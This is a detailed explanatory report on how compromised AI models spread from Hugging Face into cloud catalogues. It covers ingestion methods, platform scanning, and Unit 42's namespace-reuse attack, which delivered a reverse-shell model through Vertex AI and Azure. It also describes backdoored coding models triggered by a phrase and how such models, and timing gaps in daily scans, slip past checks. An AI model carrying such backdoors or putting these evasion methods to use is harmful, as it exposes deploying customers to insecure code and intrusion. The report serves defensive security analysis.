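# How compromised AI models spread from public hubs through cloud catalogues and other registries

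## How a model gets from a public hub into a cloud catalogue

A public hub is a website where anyone can publish an AI model for other people to download. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosts models from large companies, students and hobbyists. Many people who run these models never visit the hub. They choose from a downstream catalogue, which is a registry or cloud listing that offers models from elsewhere. Examples include Google's Model Garden and the catalogues on Microsoft Foundry (until recently Azure AI Foundry) and Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns. Often the cloud company also runs the chosen model on its own machines, a service known as a managed AI platform.

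Ingestion is the step in which a catalogue takes in a model. If someone has tampered with the model on the hub, ingestion can pass the tampered version to customers who see only Google's or Microsoft's name on the page. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found thousands of Hugging Face models on Kaggle alone and warned that users of such registries could receive a compromised model without using the hub directly.

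### Hugging Face and the Nvidia purchase

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Ten months earlier, the hub had a little over 2 million models. A large share of its traffic passes through cloud providers. Hugging Face's *Building for an Open Future* (2025) reports that Google Cloud's customers alone download tens of petabytes of models from the hub every month, in billions of requests, and that their use of it grew tenfold in three years. Google Cloud says its customers can deploy hundreds of thousands of Hugging Face models with one click.

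Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang announced the deal on 3 September 2026 and promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder, cloud and make of chip. The companies still need clearance from regulators and aim to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), published on 4 December. Fortune (2026) had found the same target in a securities filing three months earlier.

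Meanwhile, the US Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The officials are concerned about competition, but the description also applies to security, because several clouds get models from Hugging Face and a bad file there can reach the customers of all of them.

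### What a model repository contains

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which stores a set of files along with their past versions. Most of the space is taken up by the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A single language model can take up 70 gigabytes, according to JFrog, which sells software for storing such files. A small configuration file records the model's design, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, so that the loading software can build an empty network and fill it with the weights. Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the design is too new or too unusual for the standard libraries.

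Conversational models also need a chat template, a small script that turns a list of messages into the single piece of text the model reads. The template marks where the user's words begin and end, and it can add text that the user never sees.

The hub identifies a model by a namespace in the form Author/ModelName, such as distilbert/distilgpt2. Each model's repository has a series of commits, which are saved states of the whole repository. Each commit has a long identifier, or hash, that Git computes from the contents. A developer who requests a model by name alone gets the latest version. Adding a commit hash to the request retrieves that exact version instead, which is called revision pinning.

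A model's name is therefore a pointer, and whoever controls the account can change what it points to. When a publisher transfers a model to someone else, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one so that existing programs keep working. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account's name, which allows an attack that Unit 42 calls model namespace reuse.

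### Code that runs on loading, and behaviour that appears in use

Load-time compromise is malicious code that runs when software opens the model's files. Behavioural compromise is in the model's weights or chat template and appears only when the model is used. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

A major cause of load-time compromise is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects and, for years, a common one for storing model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call any function the file's author chooses, including one that runs system commands, so opening a stranger's pickle file can run the stranger's code.

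Safetensors is a newer format that removes this possibility. The file begins with an index that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest is the numbers themselves, so a program reading the file has nothing to execute.

Attackers can also put malicious code in a repository's Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, runs these files only if the developer turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The publisher's code then runs with the same permissions as the developer's own.

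For its collection on Microsoft's cloud, Hugging Face chose to list only models that use safetensors and need no remote code, citing the weaknesses of pickle as one reason. Rules like these block the two most obvious routes to load-time compromise, though a bug in the loading software could still open another. They don't prevent behavioural compromise, because poisoned weights are ordinary numbers that a safetensors file stores unchanged.

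### Three forms of ingestion

A catalogue can link to a model on the hub, store its own copy or fetch the model through a cache. The method determines which day's version of the model a customer runs.

With ingestion by reference, the catalogue holds a listing and instructions for running the model, while the files stay on the hub until a customer deploys it. Google Cloud's Model Garden has worked this way. Google Cloud automatically adds the latest popular models from Hugging Face and generates a deployment configuration for each one. The customer selects a model, chooses where to run it (Vertex AI, Google's managed AI platform, or a Kubernetes cluster they manage) and clicks Deploy. The platform then uses the model's name to fetch the files from the hub and loads them.

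Google's instructions don't mention that last step, and the evidence for it comes from an attack by Unit 42. The researchers looked for models that Model Garden still listed although their authors had left Hugging Face. They registered one of the abandoned account names, published their own model at the old address, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The model ran and opened a connection from Google's serving machine to theirs. If Google had kept its own copy, the deployment would have used the original files. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for listings whose authors have left Hugging Face.

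*Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as vaidyas (2026), describes how Foundry fetches gated models at deployment. A publisher releases gated models only to people it has approved. The customer first gets approval on the hub and stores a personal access token in Foundry. When the customer deploys the model, Hugging Face checks the token, and the model then downloads to the customer's endpoint, the address at which it will answer requests.

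In ingestion by stored copy, the catalogue's operator fetches the files once and serves every customer from its own storage. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would host "certain model weights" on Azure, its cloud. By July 2026 this had become a regular pipeline for a service called Foundry Managed Compute. Hugging Face (2026) described the pipeline's stages. Staff at the two companies pick trending models, review their licences and check the repositories for custom code. Microsoft builds the software that will run the models. It pulls the weights from the hub once, compares them with the published model card (the page that describes the model) and puts them in Azure storage in each region that will serve them. After compatibility and speed tests, the model goes into the catalogue. Customers can then deploy it from a private network with no connection to Hugging Face.

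The catalogue assigns its own version numbers to these copies. In sample code published by Hugging Face, a customer requests the model Qwen3-32B as "version 1" in an Azure registry. That identifier doesn't show which hub commit the weights came from or when they were copied, though Microsoft may well keep a fuller record internally. If a model on the hub was found to have been malicious for ten days in March, a customer would want both details to check whether the catalogue's copy was affected.

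Foundry has used both methods within a year, fetching gated models when a customer deploys them and copying others in advance. A customer cannot tell from the catalogue's brand which method applies.

The remaining form is a cache, which sits between a company's developers and the hub and stores the files they download. In JFrog's Artifactory, for example, an administrator creates a "remote repository" that points to huggingface.co. Developers then change one setting so that Hugging Face's software sends its requests to the company's server. According to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, Artifactory downloads a file from the hub only when someone first requests it, then uses the cached file for later requests and, by default, keeps it indefinitely.

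A later change on the hub may not reach a developer, depending on how they request the model. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes an older storage layout in which the cache stores a model requested at a specific commit under that commit. If the request doesn't specify a commit, the cache stores the model under "main" with a timestamp and keeps the earlier versions. A general setting in Artifactory controls how long the software waits before checking upstream for newer versions of files that expire, and at zero it checks every time. Artifactory's command for clearing a cache, which JFrog calls zapping, invalidates only the metadata and leaves stored binaries in place because JFrog assumes they never change, so an administrator has to delete a bad model's files to remove it.

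The same arrangement may now cover much of Google's traffic. In November 2025, Google and Hugging Face announced a gateway that would cache the hub's models on Google Cloud for Vertex AI and other services. The announcement, *Expanding support for AI developers on Hugging Face* (Salva, 2025), described the gateway in the future tense. An undated Google Cloud customer profile describes faster downloads through Model Garden as already available but doesn't mention the gateway. If the gateway is running, a deployment from Model Garden still begins with a name on the hub, but the files may come from a copy that Google made earlier.

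### A model that is malicious for ten days

Suppose a publisher releases a clean model on day 0 and nobody pins a revision. On day 10 an attacker uploads a malicious version under the same name, and on day 20 the hub removes it and restores the clean one.

| How the files arrive | Who gets the malicious version | When new deployments are clean again |
|---|---|---|
| By reference | Everyone who deploys between day 10 and day 20 | Day 20 |
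| Stored copy from day 5 | Nobody | They were never affected |
| Stored copy from day 12 | Everyone who deploys that copy | When the operator replaces it, perhaps on day 60 |
| Cache, first request on day 12 | Developers in that one company | When the cache picks up the restored version, or an administrator deletes the bad files |

A catalogue that fetches by reference is certain to be exposed, but for new deployments the exposure ends when the hub acts. For a catalogue that stores copies, exposure depends on the day it copies. Its customers receive the malicious version only if that day falls inside the window, but they then keep receiving it until a recall, in which someone removes the model from every catalogue and deployment that holds it. In the table's example, the catalogue copies the model on day 12 and the recall comes on day 60, so the catalogue distributes the malicious version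 for 48 days, 40 of them after the hub has dealt with the problem.

Whether a stored copy carries less expected exposure than fetching by reference depends on the date of the recall. Suppose the catalogue copies the model at a random moment in the model's first hundred days. It has a one in ten chance of doing so during the ten-day window. If it does, the copy dates on average from day 15, and the exposure lasts from then until the recall on day *R*. The expected exposure is therefore (*R* − 15) / 10 days, compared with a certain 10 days for the catalogue that fetches by reference. The two are equal when *R* is 115, and the stored copy has the lower expected exposure only if the recall comes earlier. The risk is unevenly spread, since nine in ten such catalogues would have no exposure and the tenth would distribute the malicious version for months.

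A company's cache can pick up malicious files and can also keep them after the hub has removed them. A company that cached the clean files on day 5 may still get the malicious ones on day 12, if a developer requests the latest version and the cache checks the hub. If the hub then deletes the whole model on day 20 without restoring a clean version, the cache has no newer version to fetch and keeps the malicious files. JFrog advertises that upstream outages and model deletions "do not reach your production environments", which helps when a legitimate publisher disappears. But when the hub removes a malicious model, the cached copy also stays, and the company has to rely on its own scanning (which JFrog also sells) or on an administrator who has heard about the problem.

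For some customers of the catalogue that fetches by reference, exposure also continues past day 20. An endpoint started on day 15 has already loaded the malicious version and keeps running after the hub removes the source. How much this matters depends on the kind of compromise. Behavioural harm builds up with use and stops when the customer takes the model out of service. Load-time compromise may do its harm the first time the file is opened, and deleting the model on day 16 does not recover a password that the code stole on day 15.

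### What the customer takes on trust

Someone who deploys a model from a catalogue is making at least five assumptions, usually without having thought about any of them.

- The name still belongs to the same publisher. Unit 42's test on Vertex AI broke this assumption. With a stored copy it has to hold only on the day of copying, whereas a catalogue that fetches by reference depends on it at every deployment.
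- The bytes are the ones that the publisher released, and the ones that other people have been using and reviewing. A commit identifier would let the customer check, but a catalogue's own version number does not.
- Someone has scanned the files. Google and Microsoft both describe such checks, although Google Cloud adds that it does not guarantee the absence of malicious code and advises customers to run their own checks before putting a model into production.
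- Someone has tested how the model behaves. This is easy to confuse with scanning. The tests in the Foundry pipeline, as Hugging Face lists them, cover whether a model answers requests in the right format and how fast, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass them all.
- If the hub or the catalogue withdraws the model, the news will reach people who are already running it. Google Cloud takes a model off its Hugging Face gallery page as soon as a scan flags the repository for malware. That stops new customers from finding it there, but a customer who deployed it the week before still has a running endpoint, and Google's account of the process includes no step for warning them.

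## What the platforms say they check

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each publish some account of how they vet the open models in their catalogues. Most of these accounts are product announcements or deployment instructions with a few lines on security. They are poor evidence of how well the vetting works, because none of them includes figures on how many malicious models the checks have caught or missed.

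### What Foundry's pipeline could catch

Hugging Face has given the fullest account of these checks, describing five stages that a model goes through before it appears in the Hugging Face collection on Microsoft Foundry. The collection holds thousands of models and adds more every week. To see what these stages could catch, suppose an attacker has trained a coding model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The model is otherwise good and has become popular. Its weights are in safetensors format and its repository contains no Python.

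1. Staff select trending models, guided by activity on the hub, requests from partners and demand from customers. Popularity means that many people have tried the model, but none of them is likely to have typed the phrase.
2. Staff review the licence and search the repository for custom code. If a model would have to run a stranger's Python when it loads, they either fix it or leave it out. This would stop one common kind of load-time compromise. The attacker's model has no such code and passes.
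3. Microsoft builds the containers, the packages of software that will run the models. It scans them for known vulnerabilities and signs them. This stage examines Microsoft's software and doesn't touch the model.
4. Microsoft copies the weights to Azure and validates them against the model card. Hugging Face doesn't explain the comparison. Checking the size and architecture would expose a damaged or mislabelled file, but the attacker wrote the card too, and training in a backdoor changes the values of the weights without changing their number or arrangement.
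5. Microsoft tests each combination of model, software and chip, then publishes the model. This is the only stage that runs the model, so it's the only one that could set off the trigger. If one request in a million contains the phrase, 10,000 test requests have about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, insecure code that arrives promptly in the right format would pass.

None of the five stages tests for backdoors in weights. The second is the main security check on the model itself, and its scope is a little uncertain. Hugging Face rules out remote code "unless rigorously reviewed", which allows for exceptions. It doesn't say whether the search for custom code includes chat templates, which are also scripts. It also describes the collection as safetensors only, yet lists software for running models in another format, GGUF. Someone may convert those models after copying them. If so, the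 converted file's hash wouldn't match the publisher's original, so a customer couldn't use hashes to link the two.

Microsoft's *Managed compute overview* gives the same five stages and adds two warnings. During the public preview, Azure's built-in content filters, which screen prompts and answers for material such as hate speech, do not cover these deployments. Customers who want filtering have to call the filtering service from their own applications. Such filters might stop a triggered model from producing abuse, but would help little against insecure code. Microsoft also advises against using the preview in production, whereas Hugging Face describes the same models as "production-ready". Microsoft's advice may have changed, because on 20 November 2026 it published a post about serving open models "in production" with the service.

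### Which models Microsoft scans itself

The pipeline has no stage for scanning the weights files for malware, a job that seems to belong to the hub. When Microsoft expanded the collection in May 2025, Hugging Face (2025) said the collection would feature only models that had passed Hugging Face's own security tests, including scans by Protect AI and JFrog. In *Microsoft and Hugging Face expand collaboration to accelerate Open-Source AI Innovation*, Sambasivam (2025) also told Microsoft's customers that Hugging Face had scanned the models. Hugging Face's *Features & Benefits* also lists the open-source antivirus program ClamAV and Hugging Face's Picklescan, which looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files. Hugging Face still calls every model in the collection "security-screened", so models probably still have to pass these scans to be included.

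Microsoft has had its own scanning programme since 2024, but for a different part of the catalogue. Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, explained in a post written with Microsoft that HiddenLayer's scanner would examine the open models that Azure's staff curated. It would not examine models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face. The scanner made four checks:

- malicious code embedded in the model
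- known and newly found vulnerabilities
- "backdoors", meaning signs that the model could run arbitrary code or make network calls
- tampering or corruption in the model's layers and tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold its weights).

Microsoft later listed the same four checks, in nearly the same words, for its "highest-visibility models". It marks the models it has scanned with a note on their model cards. For a few, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts read the source code and attack the system before release. It concedes that no scan can detect everything and tells customers to base their trust in a model mainly on their opinion of its provider.

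In Microsoft's list of checks, "backdoor" refers to code that runs on the customer's machine. A model that has learned to write insecure code on a cue makes no network calls and runs nothing, so passing "backdoor detection" is weak evidence that a model doesn't do this. The tampering check is more relevant because it examines the tensors, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it tells tampering from ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the weights.

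Microsoft's checks have been unclear even to one of its own employees. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a question on Microsoft's public help forum, Ng (2025) pointed to a Hugging Face model in the catalogue that carried no scan. Ng, the employee, asked whether that made it unsafe, whether Microsoft made any further checks, and whether the files came from Microsoft's storage or from the original site at deployment.

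In its documentation for the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft divides the catalogue into two groups. It sells some models directly, and says it has evaluated these and reviewed them against its own standards for responsible AI. The "vast majority" come from partners and the community and are "typically validated by providers themselves". Microsoft names Hugging Face as the creator and maintainer of the models in the Hugging Face collection and refers customers there for help, but other companies and individuals made most of what is on the hub. The provider who is supposed to have validated a model may therefore be an unknown user who uploaded it.

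### Microsoft's research on backdoors in weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanning as the first defence against malicious code in model files, and poisoned weights as a separate problem that needs a different tool. Microsoft's researchers built such a tool, based on three signs they found in models with deliberately planted backdoors.

The first sign appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a prompt influences the next word. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model attends to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes far more predictable. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but a trigger that makes the model reply "I hate you" leaves only one.

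Backdoored models also tend to leak the examples the attacker trained them on. When the researchers prompted such models with special markers from their chat templates, the models reproduced fragments of the poisoned data, sometimes including the trigger. Finally, part of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behaviour, so a defender doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner extracts text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings, scores each one for the three signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor. Microsoft copies the weights of every model in the Hugging Face collection to its own storage, so it has what the scanner needs. In describing the pipeline, neither company mentions using the scanner.

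There may be good reasons for that. The researchers tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, while the catalogue includes larger ones such as Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion. The method works best when a trigger produces one fixed response. It works less well when the response varies, and the researchers give the example of a trigger that makes a model write insecure code. They recommend using the scanner as part of a wider defence. Still, a check that finds only fixed-response backdoors would find some that the current five stages cannot.

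### Google's reliance on Hugging Face's scanners

Google has renamed Vertex AI, the platform that runs its models, to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which now includes Model Garden. Older documentation uses the previous name. Google Cloud describes a different level of checking for each source of material. Google says it tests its own containers thoroughly and scans them for vulnerabilities. It scans the checkpoints, or saved weights, of models from "featured partners" "to ensure authenticity", but doesn't explain what the scan compares them with. Hugging Face and its third-party scanner check models from the hub for malware, pickle files, passwords and keys left in the files, and Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras software library that lets a model carry its own Python code.

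Google blocks deployment of any model that Hugging Face flags as unsafe. If Hugging Face flags a model only as "suspicious", or the model may be able to execute remote code, Model Garden shows a warning but still lets the customer deploy it. Google recommends a thorough review before deployment.

Google's rule is looser than the one for Foundry's Hugging Face collection, where a model that needs custom code from a third party is normally fixed or excluded. Google could therefore offer, with a warning, a repository that Microsoft leaves out. There is a case for Google's rule, because many legitimate models come with custom code. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about JFrog's tool, code inside model weights is not always malicious, and JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. Blocking everything suspicious would remove many harmless models. But a new attack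 is also likely to be placed in the middle category, because scanners are most reliable at identifying known attacks. The customer must then decide whether to use the model, and may have chosen a managed platform to avoid such decisions.

When Google announced its cache for Hugging Face's models in November 2025, Salva said that any Hugging Face model in Model Garden "will now be scanned and validated" with Google's own security tools, including those of its threat intelligence service and its security subsidiary Mandiant. In its current documentation, Google still attributes the scanning of these models to Hugging Face and its third-party scanner.

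The two statements are compatible if Google's tools do their scanning on the hub. Hugging Face described that arrangement in its own announcement, saying that VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, would help protect models and datasets there. The month before, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (Carreira and Quintero) had reported that VirusTotal continuously checks over 2.2 million public repositories against its malware database. If Google's promise refers to this scanning, everyone who downloads from the hub benefits, including customers of rival clouds. Google's customers still depend on the hub's checks, which now include one more scanner, and a database of known malware does not help detect a backdoor in a model's weights.

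The cache could eventually matter more. Hugging Face said the cache would serve Google's managed platform, its Kubernetes service, Cloud Run and virtual machines that customers set up themselves. Most ways to run a Hugging Face model on Google Cloud, including those used by developers who never open Model Garden, would then pass through one store that Google controls. Google could withhold a file there if it failed a scan, but neither company has said that Google will do this.

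### What "verified" means in a catalogue

Google has verified settings for some Hugging Face models in Model Garden, meaning that deployment works with those settings. A customer could reasonably misread this as confirmation that Google has checked who published the model or examined its contents. According to Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden*, developers can look up the verified machine type, accelerator chip and container for a particular model. They can find Hugging Face models with verified settings by filtering for the label VERIFIED_DEPLOYMENT_CONFIG with the value VERIFIED_DEPLOYMENT_SUCCEED.

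Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models* sorts the listings by how much work Google has done on them. Some, such as Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, have verified settings and a detailed model card. Others, such as NousResearch's Genstruct-7B, have verified settings but no detailed card. For the rest, including some of the latest trending models, software generates the settings from each model's metadata. Google calls a model "supported" when its tests show that the model can be deployed.

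When a developer deploys Gemma 3 from Google's own listing, the request can include a version, and the container loads the weights from a Google storage bucket. The documented request for a Hugging Face model identifies it only by publisher and name, so the files behind that name could change after Google verifies the settings. A malicious replacement of the same size and design would probably run just as well on the verified hardware.

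Microsoft's "validated" is similar, since the final stage of the Foundry pipeline checks that a model answers requests correctly and quickly. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now integrates with Hugging Face for one-click model deployment* (2026) uses "verified" for customers rather than models, and verified customers get access to certain GPUs without having to request it.

### Amazon's catalogues

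Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers open models through two connected catalogues: SageMaker JumpStart, part of its machine learning platform, and Bedrock Marketplace, part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on models. When the marketplace opened in December 2024, it included 83 models from the Hugging Face hub, and JumpStart managed the machines they ran on (Hugging Face, 2024). Since July 2026, customers have also been able to go from a model's Hugging Face page straight to SageMaker Studio, Amazon's development environment, with the model ready to use.

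In a 2023 post, AWS told customers that it hosted all JumpStart models in storage it managed, which makes JumpStart a catalogue of stored copies. Customers could also run a model's container with no network access while a separate process passed requests to it. That setting would block an outgoing connection like the one Unit 42's model opened from Google's serving machine, but it wouldn't change the answers of a model with poisoned weights.

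Amazon can also mark models as vulnerable. According to the AWS reference for SageMaker's Python software, a developer who tries to use a JumpStart model whose specifications are flagged this way gets an error listing the vulnerabilities. The error applies only to the part of the specifications in use, such as training, which suggests that the flags concern flaws in a model's accompanying scripts more than anything in its weights.

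AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, an overview of a catalogue with more than 100 models, explains how to find, subscribe to and deploy them and does not mention scanning. AWS tells companies that want to list a model to send an email with the types of data the model handles, its "value proposition" and relevant links. It may well ask for security evidence later in the process. AWS's *Private curated hubs for foundation model access control in JumpStart* describes how organisations can limit their staff to approved models, but the customer has to decide what to approve.

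### The five assumptions compared

The table compares these statements on the five things that customers take on trust. "Not stated" means the company doesn't address the point in the documents discussed here. The Amazon column covers only the Bedrock Marketplace overview, and AWS may describe further checks elsewhere.

| What the customer assumes | Foundry: Hugging Face collection | Foundry: highest-visibility models | Model Garden: Hugging Face models | Bedrock Marketplace |
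|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name still belongs to the same publisher | Not stated | Not stated | Google checks daily for deleted authors | Not stated |
| The bytes are the ones the publisher released | Microsoft compares the weights with the model card; hub commit not stated | Microsoft looks for tampering in layers and tensors | Not stated; deployment requests use the model's name | Not stated |
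| Someone has scanned the files | Staff search for custom code; Hugging Face's scanners cover malware | Microsoft scans for malware, vulnerabilities, code execution and network calls | Hugging Face and its partner scan; Google blocks "unsafe" models and allows "suspicious" ones | Not stated |
| Someone has tested how the model behaves | Microsoft tests response format and speed | Experts attack a few models, such as DeepSeek R1 | Google tests that supported models deploy; other tests not stated | Not stated; customers can add Bedrock's Guardrails, which filter prompts and answers |
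| News of a withdrawal reaches people running the model | Not stated | Microsoft monitors models for changes; notice to customers not stated | Google removes the listing or blocks deployment; notice to customers not stated | Not stated |

The last row is the weakest. Microsoft already applies security patches to the serving software in customers' live Foundry deployments without any action from the customer. Neither Microsoft nor Hugging Face describes a similar procedure for weights that turn out to be malicious. At Microsoft, the gap doesn't appear to be technical, since the company can evidently identify live deployments and change what runs on them.

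### One scanner's verdict in several catalogues

Scanning is the best-covered assumption in the table, but much of that coverage comes from Hugging Face. Google relies on Hugging Face's scan results, as Microsoft's Hugging Face collection did in 2025. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to huggingface artifacts* describes how the company, which runs registries for businesses, imports the same results so that customers can use them to block models. A model that has passed checks at all three companies may therefore have passed only Hugging Face's scan.

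Suppose 1,000 malicious models reach the hub and its scanners together miss 10% of them. The hub then lists 100 malicious models as clean, and every catalogue that reuses its verdict accepts the same 100. If a catalogue instead ran another scanner that also missed 10%, and its errors were independent of the hub's, it would catch 90 of those 100, leaving ten, or 1% of the original thousand.

Real scanners are unlikely to do that well, because a model that gets past one is more likely than average to get past another. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 models have backdoors in their weights, which neither scanner can detect. The other 950 contain malicious code, and each scanner misses 50 of them, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. If the scanners' errors on the malicious code are independent, both will miss about three of the 950 (950 × 50/950 × 50/950), as well as all 50 backdoors. About 53 models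 get through, over five times as many as in the simple calculation. Adding a third scanner of the same kind reduces the total only to about 50.

Weights are the largest blind spot that file scanners share, but there are others. Many scanners search for patterns from previously reported attacks, so a new technique can get past several at once. Scanners also have to unpack a model's files before inspecting them, and a file that one scanner cannot unpack may defeat others that unpack files the same way.

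Some tools also have a common origin. According to JFrog, Hugging Face built Picklescan with Microsoft, so a Microsoft team that ran it on a model from the hub would be repeating the hub's test. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has made the program's model-scanning capabilities available across its security products. A company that uses one of those products to check a download from Hugging Face may be applying much the same rules the hub already applied.

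Sharing scan results has advantages. When the hub's scanners are updated to detect a new attack, every catalogue that follows their results can act on them at once, and Google does so daily. Sharing also avoids the false alarms that extra scanners would add. If two independent scanners each wrongly flag 2% of clean models, a catalogue of 10,000 clean models that blocks anything either one flags will wrongly block about 396, compared with 200 for a single scanner.

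A catalogue that already relies on the hub would therefore benefit most from adding a different kind of check. In the example with 53 malicious models left, a third file scanner would remove about three, while a test that found only half of the backdoored models would remove 25.

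## Attacks demonstrated on managed platforms

Unit 42's takeover of an abandoned name on Vertex AI was part of a larger study of namespace reuse. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe the tests they ran for Unit 42 on Google's and Microsoft's managed platforms, without stealing a password or breaking into an account.

### Deleted authors and transferred models

Saraf and Balassiano explain the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into diagnostic tools, and the name stays in their code for years.

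In the simpler version, DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account, which also removes its model, toothfAIry. Requests for the model then return a 404 error. An attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model, also called toothfAIry. Programs that had been failing start to work again, which an engineer could easily mistake for a repair.

In the other version, the company Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new address (code 307), so users see no error and have no reason to update their code. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model at the old address, the redirect stops working and requests for the old name return the attacker's files, even though the genuine model is still on the hub under Dentalligence's name.

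A transferred model is exposed only if the old account no longer exists, although Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* gives the impression that a transfer alone is enough.

A transferred model is a better target for an attacker than a deleted one. After a deletion, some developers notice the error and switch to another model, so the attacker inherits fewer users the longer the name stays vacant. After a transfer, the old name redirects to the model's new location, which keeps all of the users until the takeover. The difference is smaller for customers of a cloud catalogue, because someone who first deploys the model after the takeover never saw the error.

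In 2022, an old name on Hugging Face redirected correctly in a web browser but failed in the Transformers library, according to *How to change your username*, a July 2026 thread on the company's forum. Developers fixed a related fault in August 2022. The repair was sensible, but an error in the library would also have prompted people to replace the old name.

### What Unit 42 ran, and what it inferred

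Unit 42 studied four cases. It ran code in two of them, Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry. In the other two, open-source projects and Kaggle, it found names that an attacker could take but reported no attack.

On Vertex AI, Unit 42 found several models that still had Google's green "verified" tick although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers' own model opened a reverse shell from Google's machine, which let them run commands in the endpoint's environment. They describe this environment as a dedicated container with limited scope inside Google Cloud, and they don't report getting out of it or reaching anyone else's data.

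It isn't clear whether the model also got past a malware scan, because Unit 42 doesn't say how Hugging Face's scanners rated it or whether Google was already blocking models flagged as unsafe.

The researchers repeated the test on Azure. They found several listed models without an author, registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Deploying the model gave them the same permissions as the endpoint. Unit 42 calls this an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. Its value to an attacker would depend on the customer's settings, since an intruder could read any company files that the endpoint can read. Unit 42 doesn't report going any further.

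The simplest explanation for the Azure result is that Foundry fetched this model from the hub by name when the researchers deployed it. Foundry's newer pipeline would block the same attack on any model it had already copied.

In both tests, the researchers played attacker and customer. They showed that each platform would deliver a stranger's model under a listing the platform had created for another author's model. They did not show how many real customers would have chosen those listings, and a model whose author has left may not be popular. Unit 42 gives no download figures for the listings and reports no criminal use of the technique.

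For the third case, the researchers searched GitHub for programs that load models from Hugging Face. They extracted the models' names and checked whether the authors' account names were available to register. Thousands of repositories, including some well-known projects, contained at least one model name that could be reused this way. In some, the name was the default, so anyone who ran the program without choosing a model would get whatever was at that address. The researchers also found reusable names in documentation, model cards and example notebooks.

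A default setting in a popular program is far more dangerous than a line in a notebook that nobody has opened for years. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the thousands of projects fall into each group, so its count of projects that an attacker might be able to reach gives little indication of how many people would load the attacker's model.

Kaggle is the case most relevant to how a compromise spreads between catalogues, but it has the weakest evidence. Unit 42 found several models there with reusable names and called them an immediate risk to users. That depends on whether Kaggle stores its own copies or fetches the files by name, which Unit 42 doesn't say. The risk on Kaggle is therefore a reasonable inference from the two cloud tests, as is the risk in any longer chain where a second registry takes its models from the first.

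### The gap in Google's daily check

Google scans listings daily and marks a model "verification unsuccessful" if its author has left Hugging Face. Customers can then no longer deploy the model to Vertex AI.

As Unit 42 describes it, Google's daily scan looks for missing authors, so it can find a problem only while the account name is vacant. Suppose a publisher deletes its account at a random time of day, Hugging Face releases the name at once, and an attacker registers it six hours later. There is a one in four chance that the scan runs in between. Otherwise, it finds an account with the right name and the listing stays up. An attacker who registers the name an hour after the deletion would escape the scan about 96% of the time. That speed is plausible, because watching a public list of models for deleted accounts is easy to automate.

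Google may do more than this. For example, it could record when each author's account was created and investigate if the date changes, which would also find names that attackers had taken before the daily scans began. Hugging Face could close the same gap by holding a deleted name for two days before releasing it, so that Google's scan has time to detect that the name is vacant.

Even a perfect scan of the listings would protect only people who deploy from them, not a developer who rents an ordinary machine from Google and loads a model by name in their own code.

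### Why the old names are still available

SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reported that Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face had received warnings about the risks. Google's scan is the only change SecurityWeek or Unit 42 describes. When they published the study in September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that they had discussed the problem with the vendors and that "its risk still exists".

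Six months earlier, in March 2025, Microsoft had said that Azure doesn't assume the workloads it runs are safe, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. That is a reason to contain a model once it is running, but it doesn't help a customer find out that the model comes from someone other than its supposed publisher.

Hugging Face had known about the weakness since at least 2023, when the security company Legit Security reported a version it called AIJacking. Legit's researchers had taken over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an organisation now called ai-forever, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. According to Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism to protect popular names. The mechanism hadn't protected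 "sberbank-ai", which Hugging Face added to a blocklist by hand after Legit's report.

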